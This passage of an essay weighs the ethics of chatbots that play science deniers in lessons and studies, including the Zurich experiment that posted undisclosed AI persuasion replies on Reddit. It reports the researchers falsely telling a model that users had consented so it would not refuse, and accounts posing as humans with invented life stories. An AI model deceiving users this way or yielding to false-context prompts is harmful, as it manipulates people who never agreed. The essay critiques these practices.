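The main requirement is informed consent, which means that participants learn what will happen and what the risks are, agree freely, and can stop at any time without penalty. People who know exactly what a persuasion study is testing may behave differently, so the ethics code of the American Psychological Association allows deception, but only if the study's likely value justifies it and no design without deception would work. Researchers may not deceive people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe distress. They must explain the deception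 as early as they can, at the latest when data collection ends, and let participants withdraw their data.

That explanation is part of the debrief. An ethics board wants a debrief because participants have a right to know what happened to them, whether or not the debrief changes their beliefs.

People can consent to some deception. Researchers can tell participants beforehand that they will hear false claims, without revealing which ones, and teachers could do the same in a lesson that mixes honest characters with deniers.

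Szabó and colleagues followed the ordinary procedure for MindFort, a chatbot that challenges accurate beliefs about health and nature, obtaining a full review and approval from their departmental board before collecting any data. The website sent visitors to a consent form first and kept every lesson locked until they had opened it. The researchers later published the code and the data from all 65 participants, which lets others check the results. A school would need to take care before publishing its pupils' data, because a pupil's argument with a vaccine denier may contain private medical details.

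### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta", which the researchers used to measure persuasion. The researchers had language models write replies, checked them, and posted more than 1,700 from accounts that looked like ordinary users. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and its rules forbade undisclosed AI comments.

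Some of the accounts used invented life stories, posing as a male victim of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, another model read the user's posting history and guessed the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the reply could appeal to that person. The researchers falsely told this model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent and that it needn't worry about ethics or privacy. The weakness of letting a stated purpose prevent refusals is that a model can't check whether the purpose is true.

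An ethics commission at the university had reviewed the project beforehand. It warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging and gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The forum's moderators also objected that the researchers had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the commission.

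The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and told the forum in late April. The researchers replied that the subject was important and that asking for consent would have made the experiment impossible. Their draft paper reported that the AI replies earned deltas three to six times as often as human replies. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended the value of the findings and described the risks as minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews.

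The case for secrecy was weaker than the researchers claimed. Other experiments, including those on conspiracy theories, have measured AI persuasion with volunteers who knew they were in a study. The research can therefore be done without secrecy, though volunteers may behave less naturally than people on a forum.

Today's AI Act might not have required disclosure either. If the researchers had built their system solely for research, it would probably qualify for the research exemption, like the European Commission's example of an AI that poses as a human. Research ethics standards and data protection law would still apply, so the main safeguard in a case like this is the ethics review, but the ethics commission in Zurich could only advise.

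### Why a lesson may escape review

Ethics boards review research, which doesn't include ordinary lessons. The main American regulation defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A lesson in which 30 students argue with a chatbot posing as a flat-earther is meant to teach those students, so it doesn't meet that definition. It would become research if the teacher randomly assigned the students to two chatbots in order to publish a comparison. Even then, the American rules exempt some research on normal teaching methods from most of their requirements.

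Students could have the same experience in a lesson as in a study, but they would have less protection in the lesson, even though they are less free to refuse. A volunteer in the study can leave without giving a reason, while a student in the lesson may lose marks for leaving and has no guarantee of a debrief.

Seminars in which students build chatbots often fall between teaching and research. The groups in Magdeburg and Berlin tested their chatbots on users, and their instructors published a paper about the course. Testing software as a class exercise needn't count as research, but the case for ethics review is stronger if someone plans to publish the users' answers. A teacher who might want to publish them should ask the ethics board before the course starts, since boards generally don't approve a study after it has happened.

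A teacher can also follow the useful parts of the review procedure without a board. The teacher can tell students beforehand what the character will argue, let them choose another topic or a written exercise, and correct the false claims at the end. The alternative has to carry the same marks so that students can choose it freely.

### Children

UNESCO's 2023 *Guidance for generative AI in education and research* recommends that governments set a minimum age for children to talk to generative AI on their own. It suggests at least 13, and mentions that many people would prefer 16. The guidance concerns chatbots in general, most of which are meant to be accurate, so it would be odd to apply a lower limit to one that argues for falsehoods.

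Providers set their own age limits. As of late 2025, OpenAI required users of its consumer services to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they were under 18. Anthropic required its own users to be adults, but let other organisations build products for minors if they added safeguards. Mistral 7B's Apache licence contains no age limit, so a school that downloads the model has to set one itself.

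England's Department for Education advises schools to let pupils use generative AI only with suitable safeguards, such as close supervision and tools that filter and monitor content. Under its safety expectations, first published in January 2025, these tools should filter content throughout a conversation and alert staff when a pupil comes across harmful material, neither of which a Mistral 7B chatbot does without added software.

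Since September 2025, England's statutory guidance on keeping children safe in education has also listed misinformation, disinformation and conspiracy theories among the harmful content that pupils may meet online. A flat-earth chatbot produces such content. Under the guidance, schools should also teach pupils about online safety, so a supervised lesson that ends with a correction is defensible. Letting pupils use the chatbot for homework is much harder to defend, because nobody would supervise the conversation or correct it.

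## The ethical arguments for and against

Using a denier chatbot in class can be wrong even if it complies with every law and licence. In an open lesson, the students know that the character is wrong, so the teacher isn't lying to them, which would be the most obvious worry. It is less clear whether the chatbot still manipulates them.

### Manipulating people who know about it

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons. It defines a model's output as manipulative if it is likely to influence what people think or do, works by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves. A model playing a flat-earther who claims that photographs of the Earth are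 faked misrepresents information by design, and may well convince someone. But a student who knows the model is trying to mislead them and is looking for the flaw in its argument is using the judgement that manipulation weakens.

An open lesson can still turn manipulative. If a student runs out of replies and goes home before anyone explains the flaw, they have heard only the chatbot's misleading argument. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that manipulation is commonly considered wrong in itself, though other considerations can outweigh this. A teacher therefore can't defend such a lesson just by showing that no student ended up believing in a flat earth. The lesson also needs a benefit that outweighs the manipulation.

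Some lessons only work if the teacher keeps a secret, such as which characters are honest and which are deniers when the two take turns. People who train doctors and nurses with staged emergencies often face this problem. Alinier and Oriot (2022), in *Simulation-based education*, consider a degree of deception acceptable if learners first agree to a "fiction contract", under which they enter a realistic scene that may surprise them. They also say the deception must help learners learn without endangering their psychological safety, and must be explained in a debrief afterwards.

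A class with mixed characters can easily meet the conditions on consent and debriefing. The condition on learning is harder to meet, because Alinier and Oriot assume that learners will do better next time, and nobody has shown this for denier chatbots.

Realism is a weaker excuse for secrecy. ICE Blog's *Trickery or training?* discusses a medical simulation that misled participants about a senior doctor's role to test whether they would speak up to a superior. The researchers argued that the simulation needed the deception to be realistic. That may be fair when an exercise can't work without the secret, but students can still practise arguing with a model that claims the earth is flat when they know it is round.

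### Practice and its gentler rivals

The best argument for denier chatbots is that people can't practise answering an argument they have never heard. *Citizens Versus the Internet* makes a similar case for inoculation in general, especially on subjects where no fact-check is available. Siegert and colleagues add that laws and platform rules don't immediately help someone who has just come across an account that spreads misinformation. For example, if a woman's brother starts sending her anti-vaccine videos, regulators can't help her work out what to say to him that weekend.

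Critics can accept all this and reply that the exposure needn't be strong or improvised. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* describes inoculations that consist of a warning and a refutation, which would fit on half a page. *Lying, deceit and effective teaching*, a note from a university teaching centre, describes a professor who planted falsehoods in lectures. Students had to find them and cite a source for the truth, and the falsehoods became harder to spot over the semester. This exercise needs no software, and the professor knew the correction to every falsehood.

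That reply works better for teaching people to spot false claims than for teaching them to answer them. A printed refutation won't teach the woman to keep her temper when her brother changes the subject. The practice argument is therefore strongest when the aim is to prepare people for conversation, but even then it only supports using a chatbot that argues back. It supports using one with little safety training only if models with stronger safeguards can't fill that role.

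Researchers also disagree about how many people need the practice. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, describe two *Nature* articles from June 2024. Ecker and colleagues argued that misinformation does more harm to democracy than people think. Budak and colleagues reviewed the research on social media and found that few people see much false and inflammatory content, and that those who do are mostly looking for it. Noels and colleagues think both may be right, since Ecker and colleagues also count true but misleading information as misinformation.

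If Budak and colleagues are right that most people seldom encounter outright falsehoods, a compulsory lesson will introduce many students to claims they would otherwise have been unlikely to meet. Offering the chatbot only to people who already hear such claims from a relative would mostly avoid this problem.

Another objection is that learners bear a risk for a benefit that nobody has measured. The reply is that every teaching method is untested until someone tries it. This is a good argument for a small trial with adult volunteers, a debrief and a comparison group, but not for a compulsory lesson for a whole year group of school pupils.

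### Sparing people the real encounter

A chatbot also lets students practise without their mistakes affecting a real person. *AI Systems in Text-Based Online Counselling* (2026) discusses simulated clients with whom trainee counsellors can experiment, make mistakes on purpose and repeat a scene as often as they like, which would be unethical with a real client. The woman can likewise try mockery on a chatbot, find that it makes things worse and start again, whereas her brother would remember it. Siegert and colleagues suggest using the same technology in lessons on prejudice, so that students can learn to recognise discriminatory remarks without exposing themselves or others to them in real life.

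This spares other people, but it doesn't fully spare the student, who still has to read the remarks. *AI Automatons* (2025) separates the people an AI system imitates from those who talk to it and those who operate it, because any of them can be harmed. The seminar's incel chatbot could demean women, whom such a character blames for his loneliness, and misrepresent the lonely young men it imitates, and the class may include both.

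Some of the seminar's chatbots rewarded polite replies. If the incel chatbot did the same, a woman using it would earn points for staying polite to a character who despises her. Siegert and colleagues don't publish any of its conversations, so the character may have been less hostile than that.

In its defence, some people need this practice, such as youth workers and the parents of boys who have started repeating incel ideas. They can volunteer for it, and the builder can have the character express the beliefs without the slurs. These safeguards answer most of the objection if the course is voluntary, but very little of it if the course is compulsory.

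Believers can also object that simulated people tend to be stereotypes. *VERA-MH* (2026) warns of this for the simulated users that test mental health chatbots, and *SimSpark* (2025) for simulated social media users, which may pick up prejudices from a model's training data. That data probably contains more jokes about flat-earthers than patient conversations with them. If a whole class practises with the same foolish character, the students may learn contempt for the people it represents.

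The seminar's design could make this worse, because the student wins the conversation by identifying the character's technique. Most brothers won't concede when told "that's cherry picking", and a student who expects them to may conclude that their brother is stupid or dishonest.

Nobody seems to have measured whether chatbots that play deniers make students more contemptuous of believers, and people can write crude characters without a language model. A builder can give the character a believable reason for distrust, such as a doctor who once ignored a serious symptom, and ask someone who used to hold the belief to check the result. But a fairer, more sympathetic character may also be more likely to persuade students of the false belief.

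### Who gets to decide

When it released Mistral 7B, Mistral AI argued in *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) that developers who have a model's weights can set the guardrails and tone they want, rather than depend on a provider's choices and biases. The argument is stronger for teachers than for most developers, because a teacher knows the students, warns them about the material and is in the room if someone gets upset. A company has to write rules for people it can't see, and often can't tell a teacher from a propagandist. Historians already print propaganda posters in textbooks, and few people would want paper suppliers to be able to stop them.

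This argument is convincing when applied to the character's role. But a model with little safety training may also respond dangerously when a student mentions self-harm, and the freedom to set guardrails only helps people who are able to build them.

Teachers may also need help with the ethics, and a teacher working alone with a downloaded model has very little. *When lying, hiding and deceiving promotes learning* argues that teachers need better support in making ethical decisions about deceptive teaching methods, such as software that misinforms students about their progress so that they don't give up.

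Mistral AI also claimed that open models would be "precious safeguards against the misuse of generative AI". It said that public institutions and companies could audit the models for flaws, and that the models were the best hope for detecting misinformation efficiently. Using an open model to train people to recognise misinformation is consistent with that aim.

Three years later, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, agree that openness helps outside researchers find flaws. But they point out that once developers release an open model, they can't recall it or see how people use it. Users can also remove any marks that identify its text as AI-generated, which can make misinformation harder to detect. Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models, co-wrote the framework, so the company has little reason to exaggerate these risks.

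Mistral AI's defence of openness is an argument for open weights, and it doesn't justify leaving out safety training. An auditor can inspect the safety-trained Llama 2 chat models as easily as Mistral 7B.

Another defence is that the weights are already public, so using them in one more seminar changes nothing. This is true for propagandists, but not for a student who would never have downloaded the model. The defence also leaves out how practices become normal. *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025), a study of how developers document open models, notes that the platforms hosting them are crucial in setting norms. Universities probably influence norms too, and choosing a model for a paper because it has "almost no safety training" is a kind of recommendation. 404 Media reported that supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible, praised the release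 of Mistral 7B, but most people would give more weight to a university's approval.

This objection is probably weak when applied to a small model from 2023. Tse and colleagues limit their own framework to models near the frontier to avoid burdening the rest of the open ecosystem. A team can also improve the norm by publishing its model's worst answers and the safeguards it added. The objection would be much stronger if a university asked a company to release a new model without safety training.

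Someone also has to decide which views count as denial. Noels and colleagues note that researchers don't agree on a definition of misinformation. They warn against giving anyone, however well-meaning, the power to influence what the public considers true in debates where the truth is hard to establish.

Scepticism about green energy, another of the seminar's topics, is a harder case than the flat earth because it could include both a man who thinks wind turbines cause cancer and an engineer who thinks the grid still needs gas. A chatbot that treats them alike teaches students to see political opponents as deniers. Siegert and colleagues invite this criticism by describing their characters as people who adopt "far-right or conspiracy-theory beliefs", which groups a political position with a factual error.

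Some cases, like the engineer, are hard to judge, but the shape of the earth is still a settled question. A teacher can limit the character to claims that the evidence has shown to be false, such as that humans aren't warming the climate, and leave questions with no right answer, such as whether to tax carbon, to an ordinary debate. Publishing the list of claims before the lesson would let students and parents object. FLICC can't show whether a claim is false, because people can also defend a true claim with a fake expert or a fallacy.

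### A test of proportionality

Courts in Germany and many other countries use a four-step test to decide whether a state may restrict someone's rights, and the test also works for a risky lesson. The lesson must pass every step. First, it must have a legitimate aim. Second, its methods must be suitable, which requires only that they can contribute to the aim. Third, no less harmful alternative would work equally well. Fourth, the benefits must outweigh the harms.

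All three cases in this table use a weakly safety-trained model such as Mistral 7B.

| Case | Legitimate aim | Suitable means | No less harmful alternative | Benefits outweigh harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master's students, flat-earth chatbot, closed server | Passes | Passes | Fails if a guarded model can play the part | Passes |
| 14-year-olds, vaccine-denial chatbot | Passes | Uncertain | Fails | Fails |
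| Public web demo | Passes | Passes for showing the software, not for training people | Fails | Fails |

The seminar for master's students comes closest to passing. The students are adults, belief in a flat earth is fairly harmless, and building the chatbot teaches them about AI even if arguing with it teaches them little about denial. But a safety-trained model can probably play a flat-earther and is less likely to give a distressed student a dangerous answer, so the seminar would pass if it used one.

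The choice of Mistral 7B was easier to defend in April 2024, because Llama 2, an obvious guarded alternative, had refused about a third of the requests for false news articles in an earlier test. The choice would also be defensible today if a trial showed that guarded models dropped the role in long debates while Mistral 7B kept it, or if the course was about the effects of safety training.

For the 14-year-olds, even the second step is uncertain. Salem and Sumi (2024), in *Deception detection in educational AI*, had a talking robot head teach 22 Japanese pupils aged 14 and 15. Eight of its ten short lessons were deceptive, including one about people in Suriname eating penguins. Most of the pupils believed the robot, and all were surprised to learn in the debrief that it had deceived them. Nobody had warned them beforehand, so a class that knows about the vaccine denier should do better.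 But the result shows how readily pupils of this age can trust a machine that talks to them at school.

Salem and Sumi relied on the pupils' own consent, the school's approval and a checklist that rated the experiment as safe, and didn't ask for parental consent. Leaving parents out is easier to defend when the misinformation is about penguins than when it is about vaccines, because a pupil who believes the character may refuse an injection. Alinier and Oriot's conditions don't settle whether parental consent is needed, because Alinier and Oriot had adult learners in mind.

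The vaccine lesson fails the third step because a written dialogue can teach the same tricks with a correction beside each one. If the pupils need someone to argue with, the teacher can play the denier for ten minutes and will notice if a pupil looks worried. The lesson also fails the fourth step because it risks harm to health for a benefit that nobody has measured in pupils this age.

This result could change if a trial showed that warned pupils learned more from the chatbot than from a written dialogue, and that none of them became more hesitant about vaccines. The school would still need parents' consent and a working filter for self-harm content. A less human character might also help. In Salem and Sumi's study, pupils were less likely to fully believe the robot when it had an anime face instead of a human one, though only 11 pupils saw each face.

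The public demo is meant to let other teachers see the software, which is reasonable. A recorded conversation would mostly achieve this, and a temporary login for teachers who ask would achieve it fully. The demo also exposes strangers, some of them children, to a character whose claims nobody will correct afterwards. The demo could be acceptable if visitors chose from a menu of replies and a person had checked every line, but then it would hardly need a language model.

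Whether gentler alternatives exist depends on how the teacher describes the aim. Many can teach students to recognise bad arguments, but very few let them practise arguing for twenty minutes with someone who won't give up. A teacher could unfairly rule out every alternative by describing the aim as "using a denier chatbot", so the aim should be something students will be able to do afterwards without the chatbot.

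### Who answers for the harm

Suppose a student tells the model playing a flat-earther that they want to die, and it gives a dangerous answer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The paper is about regulated businesses whose AI acts without human approval, and Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the research. But the same criteria make sense for a classroom.

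The company that trained the model knows its weaknesses best, but it can't see how people use a downloaded copy or correct that copy. Its responsibility is therefore mainly to test the model and publish the results before release. The safety researcher Paul Röttger criticised Mistral AI on this point, telling 404 Media that a well-funded company had "a responsibility to be open about safety, or lack thereof". Mistral AI later partly addressed his criticism with a notice that the model had no moderation mechanism.

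The notice also shifts responsibility to the team that builds the chatbot. A team that picks a model because it has almost no safety training should expect dangerous answers. The team also controls the system prompt, the filters and the rule for when the chatbot stops playing the character. *Deep Persona* (2026), which describes a system for keeping characters consistent under pressure, warns that this aim can conflict with safety. The team has to settle that conflict before the first lesson, because a student who mentions suicide needs a safe response immediately.

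In the Magdeburg and Berlin seminar, the instructors chose the model, so they are more responsible for that choice than the students who wrote the prompts.

The teacher, unlike the company or the builder, knows the students, and can excuse one from the exercise or end it early. For regulated businesses, Reed and colleagues would hold the organisation that uses the AI mainly responsible, while also holding its suppliers to account. A school that uses a chatbot is in a similar position. A teacher who received a link to the chatbot but no test results isn't much to blame if its filter never worked on self-harm, but is to blame for leaving the class alone with it.

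In practice, the company, the chatbot's builder and the teacher may each hold the others responsible. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews in which Widder and Nafus found that engineers may take responsibility only for the parts they directly control. *Navigating Uncertainties* uses the term "dislocated accountability" for passing ethical concerns up or down the supply chain. With a denier chatbot, the company might leave the guardrails to its users, the builder might use the model unchanged, and the teacher might assume that the university has checked it.

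The builder could prevent much of this by giving the teacher a one-page list of the tests it ran, the dangerous answers it found, what the filters miss, and who can switch off the server during the lesson. A builder who can't provide this information shouldn't give the chatbot to a class.
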